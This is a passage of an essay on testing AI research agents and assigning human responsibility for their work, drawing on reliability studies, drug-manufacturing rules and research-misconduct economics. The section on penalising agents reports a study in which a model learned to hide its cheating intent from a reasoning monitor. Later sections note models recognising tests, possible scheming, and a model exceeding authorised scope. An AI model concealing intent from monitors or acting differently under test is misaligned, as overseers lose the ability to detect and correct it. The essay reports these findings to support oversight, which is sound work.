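The test's answer key also has to be right. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used a customer-service benchmark in which other researchers had found errors in 24 of 50 tasks. When the faulty tasks were excluded, the agents' accuracy rose markedly. Their stated confidence also matched their results better, since a faulty answer key makes a confident, correct agent look overconfident.

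### Why to run each problem several times

An agent can solve a task on one run and fail it on the next, so *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) distinguishes the average success rate from the share of tasks that an agent solves on every run.

Suppose two agents each attempt 100 problems five times, and both succeed in 90% of their attempts. The first solves the same 90 problems every time and never solves the other ten. The second has a 90% chance of solving any problem on each attempt, so it solves only about 59 problems (0.9⁵) on all five runs. A user who runs the second agent once can't tell which answers are wrong, but taking the majority answer from five runs would give the right result on about 99 problems. Repeated runs don't help with the first agent's ten failures, because it fails those problems every time. Poor consistency is therefore a reason not to rely on a single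 run, but an agent that gives the same answer every time can still be wrong.

Rabanser and colleagues score an agent's consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. Over five runs, an agent scores 1 if it succeeds every time, 0.36 if it succeeds four times, and 0.04 if it succeeds three times. It also scores 1 if it fails every time, so the score has to be read alongside the success rate.

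They ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic five times on the customer-service tasks and on 165 general assistant tasks that required web browsing and several steps of reasoning. The models came out between early 2024 and mid-2026. Accuracy rose a great deal over that period, but overall reliability, which combines consistency, robustness and well-judged confidence, improved only a little. The reliability gains were moderate in customer service and almost absent on the general tasks, which look more like research. Consistency was low for all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The agents coped better with failing tools than with reworded instructions.

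These results cover two benchmarks, with one software setup for each, and the newest models tested were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Later models may be steadier. A team can check this for its own task by running the models on its own problems.

### A worked record

Consider a safety team that wants an agent to score saved chatbot answers. For each set of 200 answers, the agent has to decide which ones are refusals, following a written definition, and report the refusal rate. The team builds 60 test folders from old projects that two people had scored by hand:

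- 30 ordinary folders;
- 15 with a planted fault, such as duplicate requests or answers from the wrong model;
- 15 with a missing file, so that nobody could calculate the rate.

Before the test, the team writes down the pass mark for each group. The record might look like this once the test is over.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Task | Score saved answers against the written definition and report the refusal rate |
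| Outside the task | Choosing the requests, explaining the results, any advice about releasing the chatbot |
| Producer | The exact model version, the list of tools, and the instructions file with its hash |
| Permissions | May read the saved answers and write to its own run folder; no internet access |
| Test | 60 unpublished folders, five runs each, 300 runs in total |
| Ordinary folders | Needed: rate within one percentage point of the hand count on all five runs, for at least 27 of 30. Result: 28. **Pass** |
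| Planted faults | Needed: fault reported on all five runs, for at least 12 of 15. Result: 9. **Fail** |
| Missing files | Needed: no invented rate in any of 75 runs. Result: none. **Pass** |
| Decision | Use only on folders that a script and a person have already checked for faults |
| Ends | On any change of model, tools, instructions or type of data, and in any case after three months |

The agent did the right thing in 275 of the 300 runs (92%), but that score alone would have hidden its main weakness, since 22 of the 25 failures were planted faults that it did not report. The team cannot solve this by using the agent only on "ordinary" folders, because nobody knows in advance which folders contain a fault. Somebody else has to look for faults first, as the decision in the record provides.

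Pass marks are easier to defend when the team knows how well people do the same job. If a colleague takes the 15 faulty folders and finds the fault in only eight, the agent is no worse than the person it would replace, and the team needs a better way to find faults. Drapeau suspects that most organisations have never measured the error rate of the human work they plan to automate, although testing a colleague on 15 folders takes about a day.

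The record lapses when the supplier releases a new version and the team wants to use it. Three hundred 15-minute runs take 75 hours of agent time, which would cost $300 at the $4 an hour that Chen and colleagues reported. That is cheap enough to repeat with every new model. Hsu and colleagues distinguish changes that void the document from those that require repeating only some of the tests. A new charting tool might need only some of the tests, but new instructions should need the full test because rewording can matter so much.

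If the team rewrites the instructions after each failure and retests on the same folders, an inadequate version may eventually pass by luck, as with any check that a producer can retry. The team should therefore log every attempt and set aside some folders for testing only the final version.

A script can grade the refusal rates. It is harder to judge whether a note in the agent's report identifies the planted fault, and if another model does the judging, that model needs testing too. In *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 compared systems for evaluating agents and named a winner or a tie. Three runs of the same comparison all agreed in 76.3% of cases. The paper gives a chance rate of 33.3%, but that is the rate for two random verdicts. Three would all agree about 11% of the time, so the grader did well above chance. The verdict still changed between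 runs in nearly a quarter of comparisons.

### How drug regulators place AI

Regulators of drug manufacturing have tried to write this kind of test into rules. The European Medicines Agency's inspectors and PIC/S, an international association of medicines inspectorates, have proposed *Annex 22*, a draft addition to the European guidelines on good manufacturing practice (GMP). The draft supplements an existing annex on computerised systems, so it treats an AI model as equipment that a company has to validate.

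Much of the worked record has a counterpart in the draft. An expert in the process describes the intended use and approves the acceptance criteria before testing starts. The criteria must require the model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces, and they may differ between subgroups. The company keeps the test data away from the model's developers and records when and how many times it used the data. After any change to the model, the system around it or the process, the company must evaluate whether to test again and justify any decision not to.

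The draft applies only to static models, which do not learn during use, and to deterministic ones, which give the same output for the same input. It excludes generative AI and large language models, and adds that companies should not use them in critical applications, those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. For other uses, qualified staff remain responsible for ensuring that the output is suitable. The draft therefore returns to a producer check on the human for the excluded models.

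Determinism makes a test more informative, because a given input will produce the same result the next time it occurs. That result can still be wrong, and the company still can't be certain how the model will handle inputs that the test left out. Language models also cannot easily meet the requirement to be deterministic. Rabanser and colleagues set randomness to zero where possible, but results still varied between runs, which they attribute to causes such as hardware rounding and server load.

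Drapeau objects that drug makers already validate variable processes, such as potency tests on living cells, by measuring the variation and keeping it within limits. That answers the point about determinism, but he also lists requirements that language models would still fail. A model's explanation of a decision is itself model output and may not reflect how the model reached the decision. The probability a model assigns to its words is not the probability that they are true. A company that uses a model over the internet may not notice when the supplier changes it.

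The final annex may drop the exclusion. EMA received about 1,300 comments on the draft and, according to its summary of a February meeting with industry (EMA, 2026), expected to publish the final document by the end of the year. It then held a workshop on June 30 and July 1, 2026. According to EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* page, the consultation had suggested support for allowing generative AI, and the agency wanted expert advice on guardrails and other controls. It asked how the annex could accommodate models whose output varies, and whether for some critical decisions no combination of guardrails and human oversight would be enough.

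The first day of the workshop was open, and the drafting group reviewed the contributions in private on the second. EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) lists speakers from industry or professional associations to lead all six topics. Their affiliations don't make their evidence wrong, but manufacturers who want to use these systems have an interest in a softer rule.

Drapeau found no final text as of August 11, and the inspectors planned to send one to the European Commission in the last quarter of 2026. A newsletter from the trade publication Pharmaceutical Online, *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* (2026), still described the annex as a draft on November 17. The July 2025 exclusion is therefore still the published position but is not yet in force.

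The FDA took a different approach in its January 2025 draft guidance. As Drapeau describes it, a company assesses whether the model's output is credible for one defined context of use, instead of validating the model in general. The assessment has seven steps and is proportionate to the risk. This is closer to the qualification record above, because the evidence applies to a particular use rather than to the product. In November, *Artificial Intelligence In Life Sciences* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring, still described both the American and the European frameworks as evolving.

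American bank regulators have also left these systems out of their rules, but with the opposite effect. Their April 2026 guidance on model risk management does not cover generative or agentic AI, and Hsu and colleagues point out that this gives banks more freedom but no statement of what supervisors expect.

None of these rules binds someone who asks an agent to run alignment experiments. Annex 22 is still a good checklist for that person, even though its drafters would exclude the agent.

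### What is easier to test in a model than in a person

A laboratory that hires 40 technicians needs a training record for each, but one record covers 40 copies of an agent with the same model, tools and instructions. All 40 copies would also share any weakness, as Hsu and colleagues note about faulty shared components.

A team can also test an agent far more than it can test a person. Few professions could test each member on 60 cases before every new kind of task. An agent can attempt the same folder five times without remembering the earlier attempts, provided that the team clears its memory between runs. A person would recognise the folder the second time, and a colleague who kept finding planted faults would start looking for them or decide to leave.

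Researchers can also try to work out what a model is computing from its internal activity, which has no real equivalent for a colleague. Carlsmith thinks that large amounts of this interpretability research, done by capable AI systems, could plausibly help quite a lot in deciding how far to trust a model, though he is not sure. For now this is mostly an option for developers, because users of commercial agents usually have no access to the internal workings and have to rely on tests of behaviour.

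### What a passed test leaves open

Skill at one task predicts a model's other skills less reliably than it predicts a person's. Success on 28 of 30 sets of refusals is good evidence that an agent can handle the next set, weaker evidence that it can score a chatbot's honesty, and hardly any evidence that it can design the experiment. The record's list of excluded tasks is therefore as important as the task the agent qualified for, and users will be tempted to ignore that list once the agent has done well for a month.

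Hsu and colleagues observe that if people approve an agent's steps as a formality, the agent is in effect working on its own, regardless of the policy. They suggest measuring how long each approval takes and how often people edit or reject a proposal, and occasionally inserting an incorrect proposal to see whether anyone notices.

Test problems with one known answer also do not show how much results vary with the choice of method. In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), 150 agents running two of Anthropic's models, Sonnet and Opus, analysed the same New York Stock Exchange data. Agents that measured trading volume in dollars found that it grew 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found that it fell 4.6% a year. On market efficiency, a purely computational choice between two options, both valid in the existing literature, moved the median estimate from +1.6% to −0.6%.

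For each question, one such choice dominated, explaining up to 95% of the differences between agents. Most of the spread in those results was therefore not random noise, and whoever sets the task can remove much of it by specifying the choice or asking for the result under both options. Running many agents is a good way to discover which choices matter, but it will not find them all, since human researchers had proposed some that no agent did.

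An agent's instructions can push its analytic choices in a particular direction. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) gave agents different personas and asked them to analyse the same data in political science, public health, psychology and biology. Changing the persona alone was enough to produce opposing conclusions, in line with each persona's beliefs. On an immigration data set that 42 human teams had also analysed, the agents reproduced 72% of the gap between the estimates of teams with different ideologies. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) also found that the persona and the model each changed how often agents supported a hypothesis. Removing the runs that did not comply with the task's requirements reduced the differences between personas but did not eliminate them.

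Artifact checks did badly here. An independent AI review of methods passed 86% of the reports, and a majority of human experts passed 78%, even though the reports contradicted one another. The reviewers saw only the final reports, and each analysis was defensible on its own. Anyone who had read the agent's instructions would have seen the persona immediately. This is a strong argument for requiring the complete instructions with every report and reading them first, a producer check that takes very little effort. Few people would tell an agent to hold a political view, but requests like "show that our method works" are common and could have a similar effect.

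Version changes are a minor problem when the team controls the model, because it can keep using the old version until the new one has passed. If the supplier hosts the model, the team can run ten of its test folders every week and compare the results with those in the record. A marked drop would suggest that something has changed, even if the version label is the same.

### When the output is hard to judge

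Carlsmith distinguishes output-focused from process-focused evaluation. His example is a string theory textbook written by professors. A reader can check the book's contents or consider how the professors came to write it, and most people do some of each. Process evidence matters more as the output becomes harder to judge, and it is the only evidence left if nobody can judge the output.

He treats process evidence as a question about generalisation. People can judge an agent's work on some tasks, and they want to know whether it will behave the same way on tasks where they cannot. The qualification record relies on a narrower version of the same inference, from 60 old folders to the next new one. Those folders are far too little evidence that the agent can judge whether a chatbot is safe to release.

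He also thinks this evidence may be harder to get for an AI system than for a colleague. Someone who has worked with a researcher for years often has good reason to believe that she is trying to do good research and not merely to please whoever evaluates it. That belief applies to new kinds of work because it is about her aims, not her skill at one task. Hundreds of test runs can measure an agent's skill more precisely than any reference letter, but they are weaker evidence of what it will do when the correct answer would not please the reader. A model that recognises a test may also behave better in it than at work, and Carlsmith warns that a scheming system could deliberately mislead its testers.

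The planted faults and impossible tasks help a little, because they deliberately set pleasing the reader against being right. They work best when they look like ordinary work, so the team should take them from real projects and mix them in with the agent's normal assignments.

A team could also test an agent's judgement using the team's own past decisions. Suppose that a year ago the team had to decide from preliminary experiments whether a training method would still work on a larger model, and has since found out. It can give the agent only the preliminary results, ask for its opinion, and compare that with what happened. The outcome has to be unpublished, or the model may already know it. Most teams will have only a handful of such cases, too few for a pass mark, but few other tests of judgement have a known answer.

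## Deciding who answers for the work

Agents and people can both pass a test and still produce careless work the next day. Research institutions deal with that risk in people by making them answer for their work. A researcher who invents data may lose a job, a grant and a reputation. Delegating the work to an agent removes that protection unless someone else answers for it. How well do penalties work on people, and what could replace them when an agent does the work?

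### When misconduct does not pay

The economist Gary Becker set out the basic reasoning in a 1968 study of crime. On average, misconduct leaves a person worse off when the chance of detection times the penalty exceeds the gain. Suppose faking a result would bring a researcher benefits worth one year's salary, and exposure would cost ten years' salary. Faking then loses money on average if the chance of detection is above 10%.

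*The Economics of Scientific Misconduct* (Lacetera and Zirulia, 2011) models this as a game between an author and a reader. The author, whose project has failed, decides whether to fake a success, and the reader decides whether to check the published paper. An author who fakes a success gains B if the reader doesn't catch it and loses g if the reader does. If the reader checks with probability q, the average gain from faking is (1 − q)B − qg, which is zero when q = B/(B + g). For example, if B is one year's salary and g is nine years' salary, the average gain is zero when the reader checks 10% of papers.

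Because checking takes time, readers would stop doing it if no author ever faked results. Faking would then become safe, so the model always contains some fraud. Harsher penalties don't necessarily help. When readers check some of the time, raising the penalty from 9 to 19 years' salary lets them check only 5% of papers, while authors fake as many results as before, so more fakes go undetected. Checks by journal editors don't always deter fraud either, because readers respond by checking less.

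The model assumes that every check succeeds and that nobody makes honest mistakes, and few scientists are this calculating. But the danger it describes is real. A reader who knows that somebody will suffer for an error has less reason to look for one.

Deterrence is also weaker when fraud takes time to discover. In the model in Zollman's *The Scientific Ponzi Scheme* (2019), a fake study brings three times the credit of an honest one but has a 25% chance of discovery in each period, and the author loses credit once it is discovered. A single fake is not worthwhile. However, credit also brings grants and staff, which a dishonest scientist can use to produce more fakes before anyone discovers the earlier ones, and over a career this can be worthwhile. Zollman offers the model only to show that this is possible. He also doubts that much harsher punishment would solve the problem, since investigators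 often can't tell fraud from ignorance, and a scientist might hide a failed replication to avoid destroying a friend's career.

### What happens to careers

The penalty is the easiest part of the condition to study, because a retraction (a journal's withdrawal of a published paper) leaves a public record. *The Career Effects of Scandal* (Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger, 2015) compared 376 members of US medical faculties who had a retraction with 759 who had published in the same journals without one. It counted citations to each person's earlier papers, excluding papers on the same topic as the retracted one. After a retraction, these citations fell by 10% on average relative to the comparison group, and by almost 20% in clear cases of misconduct. Eminent scientists lost more citations than others after misconduct, but not after honest mistakes.

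A formal finding of misconduct has heavier consequences. The US Office of Research Integrity investigates fraud in federally funded health research. According to Scientific American's *Dollar Costs of Scientific Misconduct Smaller Than Feared*, of 44 scientists who had published in the three years before a finding against them, 24 had published nothing three years after it, though the other 20 were still publishing. Funding for the scientists with findings fell from about $23 million in the five years before to under $7 million in the five years after. Charles Glueck, a cholesterol researcher whom the National Institutes of Health censured in 1987, had to resign from his university and never received the agency's money again, but he found another post and was still doing research in 2014.

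Memon, Makovi and AlShebli (2023), in *Characterizing the effect of retractions on publishing careers*, followed 14,579 authors of 4,578 papers retracted between 1990 and 2015. Of the authors who had stopped publishing by 2020, 45.9% had stopped in the year of the retraction or the year before. Many young researchers leave anyway, so Memon and colleagues also matched 2,743 of the authors with similar people who had no retraction, and those with a retraction still left earlier. Authors who stayed went on to have more collaborators than their matches, but the colleagues they kept were less senior. The main analysis excludes people with several retractions, who probably include the worst offenders.

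The penalty does not always fall on the person at fault. In the same data, authors in the first three years of their publishing careers were much more likely than others to leave. Azoulay and colleagues also describe a study by Jin and colleagues in which senior authors of retracted papers escaped mostly unharmed while their junior co-authors often suffered badly. EASE's *Linking citation and retraction data reveals the demographics of scientific retractions* (2025) reports that 3.3% of the most-cited scientists have at least one retraction. Some of those retractions corrected honest errors, so 3.3% is not the share of leading scientists who got away with fraud, but scientists can clearly succeed despite a retraction.

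These studies measure the penalty after detection, but the deterrence condition also depends on the chance of detection and the gain. MIT News, reporting on the work by Azoulay and colleagues, notes that both remain unclear because a study of retractions can include only suspect work that somebody found. Penalties probably restrain many researchers, but the number is unknown.

A retraction also gives readers information about a scientist's reliability, which is how Azoulay and colleagues explain the lost citations. Suppose a reader thinks a scientist is 80% likely to be reliable, and that unreliable scientists have retractions four times as often as reliable ones. After one retraction, the probability falls to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2 × 4), or 50%. The reader then trusts the scientist's other papers less, even with no wish to punish.

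### Relying on a colleague's character

The philosopher John Hardwig argued in "The Role of Trust in Knowledge" (1991) that penalties and checks can never be enough. Modern research needs more skills and time than any one person has, so scientists constantly accept results they cannot check. A biologist who uses a statistician's analysis depends on the statistician being truthful, competent, careful and aware of the limits of their competence. Hardwig thought better institutions could reduce this dependence on character but not remove it, because the people who run the checks and impose penalties need good character too. *Moral trust & scientific collaboration* similarly argues that collaboration is rational partly because scientists trust their colleagues' moral motives and not only the threat of sanctions.

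Machery (2025), in *Science Without Trust*, accepts that scientists depend on one another but denies that they have to trust one another. He defines trusting a colleague's report as assuming that she has good reasons for it, and relying on her as assuming only that she can have good reasons and tries to. A baseball manager relies on a hitter, since even the best hitters fail more often than they succeed. Reliance is justified if it rests on evidence that really indicates competence and intention.

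Machery gives the example of a senior scientist who discovered that a postdoctoral researcher had been making up data. She had stopped reviewing his original data after his first exciting results. Machery advises someone in her position to keep collaborating, but on the basis of evidence about each person.

His distinction is useful for agents because it separates two things a user needs to know. Test results can show that an agent is able to do the work, but they are weaker evidence that it "tries". Carlsmith's comparison with a long-standing colleague suggested this, and such a colleague also has a lot to lose.

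### Penalising an agent

Detection is the only part of the deterrence condition that can work better for an agent than for a person, because software can record every command. But an agent has no salary, reputation or career to lose, so its expected penalty is zero even if detection is certain.

If an agent invents a number, the user can end the session, but other copies of the same model carry on as before, with no memory of what happened. Adding a threat to the instructions doesn't give the agent anything to lose. It might change the agent's behaviour, as any rewording might, and it needs testing in the same way.

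The developer can do more by retraining the model to make the unwanted behaviour less likely. Retraining differs from punishment, although people often compare the two. A penalty deters someone who remains the same person and decides to avoid it, while retraining produces a different model, which needs a new qualification test.

Retraining a model on the errors a check catches can teach it to make errors the check misses, whichever check is used. Suppose a check catches nine out of ten invented numbers, and the developer penalises the model for each one caught. The model can reduce its penalties by inventing fewer numbers or by switching to the kind the check misses. The training signal is the same in both cases, so it doesn't favour honesty over concealment.

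Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) observed the second outcome in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*. They trained a model on coding tasks in which it could cheat, and a second model read its written reasoning and flagged any plan to do so. When the researchers penalised the flagged reasoning, the model kept cheating at a significant rate but stopped writing down its intention, so the monitor was no longer useful. People can also learn to hide misconduct after being punished, but fear of punishment restrains many people who have never experienced it. A model that the developer has not retrained has no equivalent restraint.

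Failures are still informative when the worker is an agent, and more so than when the worker is a person. If one technician invents a measurement, that is little evidence about the other technicians, but copies of an agent share their weaknesses. If one copy invents a measurement, the user should lower their confidence in every similar result from that version and recheck the ones that matter. Those results are easy to find if the user has a record of which version produced each one.

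### Withdrawing a model

The closest equivalent to ending a researcher's career is a developer withdrawing a model version. For example, a developer might cancel a release after finding in internal tests that the new model does not reliably stay within the scope its operators have authorised.

This decision resembles disqualifying a laboratory under GLP, because it removes a producer for its conduct instead of correcting one piece of work. It protects users from all copies of the model at once, which no penalty for one researcher could do. The developer loses a product launch and so has a reason to behave differently next time, but the model has nothing at stake and is not deterred.

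For someone with a folder of agent-written results, the protection is limited. The developer chooses the tests, runs them and decides what result is bad enough to act on. In this example the developer is also testing for dangerous behaviour, and a model that stays within its permissions may still report the wrong baseline. A developer is unlikely to withdraw a popular model because it sometimes gets a number wrong. But the user can withdraw it from one task by ending its qualification, without anyone's agreement.

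### Why editors require a human author

Publishers have decided that AI systems cannot be responsible for published work. In 2023, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, added a rule that journals should not list chatbots as authors because they "cannot be responsible for the accuracy, integrity, and originality of the work". The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals, gave the same reason that year: AI tools "cannot take responsibility for the submitted work". It added that they are not legal entities, so they cannot declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright. Both rules apply however good the system is.

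Conferences and preprint servers have since introduced penalties to enforce human authors' responsibility. Invented references are an obvious target because a language model can produce a convincing citation to a paper that does not exist. The International Conference on Learning Representations, one of the main machine-learning conferences, told authors in August 2025 that they remained responsible for whatever a language model contributed. In November it announced that it was rejecting papers with invented references outright and that it considered such references a breach of its code of ethics.

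In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs the computer science section of the preprint server arXiv, described a stricter penalty. Authors face a one-year ban if their submission contains clear evidence, such as invented references, that they did not check a language model's output. After the ban, a peer-reviewed journal or conference has to accept their papers before they can post them on arXiv. The reasoning is that a reader who finds such evidence can't trust the rest of the paper either.

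These rules satisfy the deterrence condition about as well as any rule in research. Anyone can discover an invented reference by searching for it, and a year's ban is a serious loss in a field where people post their work before publication. The penalty also falls on authors, who can prevent the fault by looking up their references, which takes perhaps an hour for 40 of them.

Few other errors are as easy to check for as a nonexistent reference. Confirming that all 40 references in a paper exist does not show that they support the sentences citing them, or that the experiment was sound. An accurate reference list used to be weak evidence that an author had read the literature, but now it may show only that the author ran a search.

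### The Purolea letter

The fault was harder to see in the case of Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a small company in Livonia, Michigan, that made homeopathic drugs, including products for shingles and genital herpes. FDA inspected the company from October 28 to 30, 2025, and sent its owner a warning letter on April 2, 2026.

FDA's *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026) records that the company told inspectors it used AI agents to help it comply with FDA regulations. The agents had created its drug specifications, its procedures and its master production or control records, which set out how staff must make and check each batch. The company had not reviewed these documents to make sure they were accurate and met the rules.

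The inspectors also found that the company had distributed its drugs without process validation, which is documented evidence that a manufacturing process consistently gives a product of the required quality. The company replied that it had not known about the requirement because the AI agent had never told it.

Inspectors also found insects, filth and leaves in the facility, and opening the loading door exposed the manufacturing area to the outdoors. The company released products without testing them for microbes and relied on its suppliers' certificates without establishing that the suppliers' tests were reliable. Its quality unit, the staff responsible for approving or rejecting the firm's products and procedures, had not made sure that anyone reviewed the batch records before release. The company had stopped production by the time of the letter, but some of its unexpired products were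 still in distribution, and FDA asked how it would verify them.

FDA treated the failure to review the AI-drafted documents as a violation of an existing rule, 21 CFR 211.22(c), which makes the quality unit responsible for approving procedures and specifications. It did not object to AI drafting the documents. If the company resumes production and uses AI for this work, an authorised human representative of the quality unit must review and clear any output or recommendation from an agent. FDA did not need to decide what an AI agent is, because people already had the duty to approve the documents.

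The agent does not deserve all the blame, since a company with insects in its manufacturing area might well have skipped process validation without AI. In Eglovitch (2026), *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing*, the attorney Kalie Richardson says that the problems were rudimentary and that nobody at the company knew enough to recognise when the AI was wrong. The agent let people without that knowledge produce the paperwork.

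That also casts doubt on the remedy. Someone in Purolea's quality unit could have read and signed every document and still missed the same requirement, since the company did not know it existed. Omissions are particularly hard to catch this way because a reviewer can check each sentence of a procedure against the rules, but will notice a missing procedure only by starting from a separate list of what the rules require. FDA partly addresses this by advising the company to hire a qualified consultant to audit the whole operation if it resumes. The consultant would bring the knowledge of the rules that a reviewer needs.

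### When a signature helps

A signature reduces errors only if the signer has the ability and time to check the work. The deterrence condition shows why a penalty cannot make up for a lack of either. Suppose that 20% of an agent's reports contain a serious error, that any error the signer approves has a 10% chance of being discovered later, and that the signer then faces a penalty equivalent to 200 hours' work. Checking a report takes four hours.

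| | Signer who would find 90% of errors | Signer who would find 10% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss that checking prevents | 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 200 = 3.6 hours | 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 200 = 0.4 hours |
| Penalty at which four hours of checking pays | About 222 hours | 2,000 hours |

The figures are invented, but the pattern is general. A slightly higher penalty is enough to make the expert check. The other signer would need a penalty nine times as large, and would still miss most of the errors. Below those penalties, both are better off signing without reading, so the organisation has someone to blame but its reports are no more reliable.

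Agents make the shortage of time worse because they write quickly. Tracing the 77 uncertified numbers in the earlier example took nearly four hours. A person who signs ten such reports a week would spend almost the whole working week on this check, leaving little time to read the arguments or the code.

The signer also has to decide which parts of a report to check, and the text gives little help. Gautam, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools*, watched 15 researchers think aloud as they used AI tools to explore literature and develop research ideas. The confident tone of the output made it harder for them to tell which parts needed the most scrutiny. They found ways to compensate, but these often added to their mental effort. The sample was small and mostly doctoral students, and they were doing early-stage work,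 not approving finished reports. The problem is probably at least as bad for someone who signs a report without having seen how it developed.

In many organisations, the job of signing would go to a junior employee, who is least able to refuse a deadline. The evidence on retractions suggests that junior people already bear more than their share of the blame. A manager who sets the number of reports and the deadline should sign as well, so that the penalty also falls on the person who decides how much time there is for checking.

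Signers give readers more information if they say what they did. For example, a signer might write, "I traced every number in the summary table to its run and read the code that divides the data, but I did not check the literature review." Readers then know which parts nobody has examined. This is also fairer to signers, who answer for particular checks rather than thousands of decisions made by software. If nobody is willing to sign for the main conclusion, readers learn something important about it.

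### Trusting the agent's judgement

All of this assumes that responsibility has to rest with a person. The philosopher Inkeri Koskinen gives a reason for that assumption. In her view, scientists can trust results they cannot reproduce because they belong to a community whose members can question one another's judgement and hold one another responsible. An AI system cannot take part in this, so people can rely on it as far as there is evidence that it is reliable, but cannot trust it in the same way.

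Others accept that people need trust when they can't see how a result came about, but deny that trust requires a moral agent. They argue that it requires discretion, meaning sound judgement where the rules don't settle a case. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh has written about discretion in public administration, where officials sometimes face cases the rules did not foresee. An official who uses judgement in such a case is applying the rules sensibly rather than evading them.

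Alignment research has many such cases. Suppose that an agent has to count deceptive answers by a chatbot, and the written definition mentions only false statements. The chatbot gives an answer that is literally true but leaves the user with a false belief. Somebody has to decide whether that counts, and the decision may change the results of the whole study. If a person has to settle every such case, delegation saves little time. The argument for discretion is that people could safely leave these decisions to an agent without first proving that its values are right, provided that it meets three conditions:

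1. It is able to deal with cases that the rules leave open.
2. It handles such cases in a stable and predictable way.
3. People can find and correct its mistakes, and it does not resist correction.

This standard is lower than complete insight into the model, but it is reasonable, since nobody demands complete insight into a colleague. On Machery's definitions, it is closer to reliance than to trust, because it requires evidence about the agent instead of assuming that the agent's reports are sound.

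The evidence so far on the second condition is discouraging. Rabanser and colleagues found low consistency between runs in all the models they tested, even on tasks with a correct answer. The experiments with personas showed that changing an agent's instructions can reverse its conclusions. An agent that counts misleading answers as deceptive one day and honest the next is not exercising discretion in any useful sense.

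The third condition is harder to test because a model may recognise a test and behave differently in it. Nobody can correct mistakes that a model would make at work but does not show in tests. In Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, reported that the model often remarked that it was probably being tested. Apollo found no severe misalignment in its preliminary work, but did not believe it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

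Giving an agent discretion therefore shifts checking from individual results to the agent's habits of judgement, for which there is no accepted measure. A team could start by collecting unclear cases from its own projects, having two people decide each one separately, and comparing the agent's decisions with theirs over several runs. Where the two people agree and the agent matches them every time, there is some reason to leave similar cases to it. Where they disagree, the team first has to decide who among them will set the definition.

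## Dividing the checking effort

A person who signs for an agent's work rarely has time to apply every check to every result, and the best use of their time depends on the task. Ouchi's *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms* (1979) proposes a rule for choosing controls in companies, and the rule also suits agents. Managers who can measure the output should measure it. If they can't, but they understand the process, they should supervise how people work. If they can do neither, they have to rely on people who share the organisation's values.

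Ouchi illustrated the difference with the parts division of a large company. Its purchasing department had 22 employees, who bought about 100,000 different items a year, while its warehouse needed about 1,400 people to store and ship them. The buyers could compare several suppliers' prices without knowing how any of them made the part, but the warehouse foremen had to watch people work.

### Four agent tasks in Ouchi's scheme

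The table adds an agent task to each of Ouchi's four cases.

| | Process well understood | Process poorly understood |
|---|---|---|
| Output easy to measure | Measure the output or supervise the work. Ouchi's example: the Apollo moon programme. Agent task: a benchmark run | Measure the output. Ouchi's example: a fashion boutique. Agent task: an experimental design, with reservations |
| Output hard to measure | Supervise the work. Ouchi's example: a tin-can plant. Agent task: a data analysis | Rely on shared values. Ouchi's example: a research laboratory. Agent task: an overall safety assessment |

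In a benchmark run, the agent tests a model on a fixed set of questions and reports the score. Every step is known in advance, and a second run will show whether the score is right. Ouchi would choose the cheaper control, which is usually to run the code again. He made an exception for Apollo, where one failure would have been so serious that hundreds of controllers monitored every step. An agent that can change live systems while it runs the benchmark deserves similar supervision.

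Nobody knows the right answer to a data analysis beforehand, so a checker can't compare the output with it. The checker can instead read the code and the logs, because statisticians know what careful work looks like.

No set of rules guarantees a good experimental design. A team can still test a design on a case with a known answer, for example by checking whether it detects a behaviour the team deliberately trained into a small model. Missing the behaviour shows that the design is no good, but detecting it is weaker evidence that the design works, because real misbehaviour may look different. When nobody can construct a case with a known answer, the design belongs with the safety assessment.

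Bowkis and colleagues consider overall safety assessments so dangerous to delegate because nobody can safely measure whether one is right or write down steps that would guarantee it. In such cases, Ouchi's control is to recruit people whose long training has taught them the right values. He warns that this works badly when turnover is high, and that an organisation relying on it can go badly wrong before anyone corrects it. The control suits agents poorly, because developers replace models every few months and tests reveal little about a model's values. People should therefore make the assessment, even if agents supply much of the evidence.

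This division fits the results of a study described in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), in which agents that reviewed 72 student research projects reliably caught technical, code and data problems but missed problems of interpretation and context.

Ouchi thought that close monitoring offends employees and leads them to do only what is required. Monitoring an AI agent avoids this problem, but someone still has to read the logs.

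### What two checks leave behind

In a hypothetical example, an agent delivers 200 results, and 60 of them are wrong. The reader re-runs every analysis, which exposes 40% of the errors, and then traces the reported numbers to their sources, which exposes half of the remaining errors. Neither check rejects a correct result.

| Stage | Correct results | Wrong results |
|---|---|---|
| Delivered | 140 | 60 |
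| After re-running | 140 | 36 |
| After tracing the numbers | 140 | 18 |

The checks catch 70% of the errors, but 18 of the 158 results the reader accepts (11.4%) are still wrong.

The general formula for the share of accepted results that are wrong is

e·m / (e·m + 1 − e)

where e is the share of results that were wrong to begin with and m is the share of errors that all the checks together miss. Here e is 0.3 and m is 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3. The top of the fraction is the share of all results that are wrong and pass, and the bottom adds the correct ones.

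| Wrong at the start (e) | Errors missed (m) | Wrong among accepted results |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 11.4% |
| 5% | 30% | 1.6% |
| 30% | 60% | 20% |
| 5% | 60% | 3.1% |

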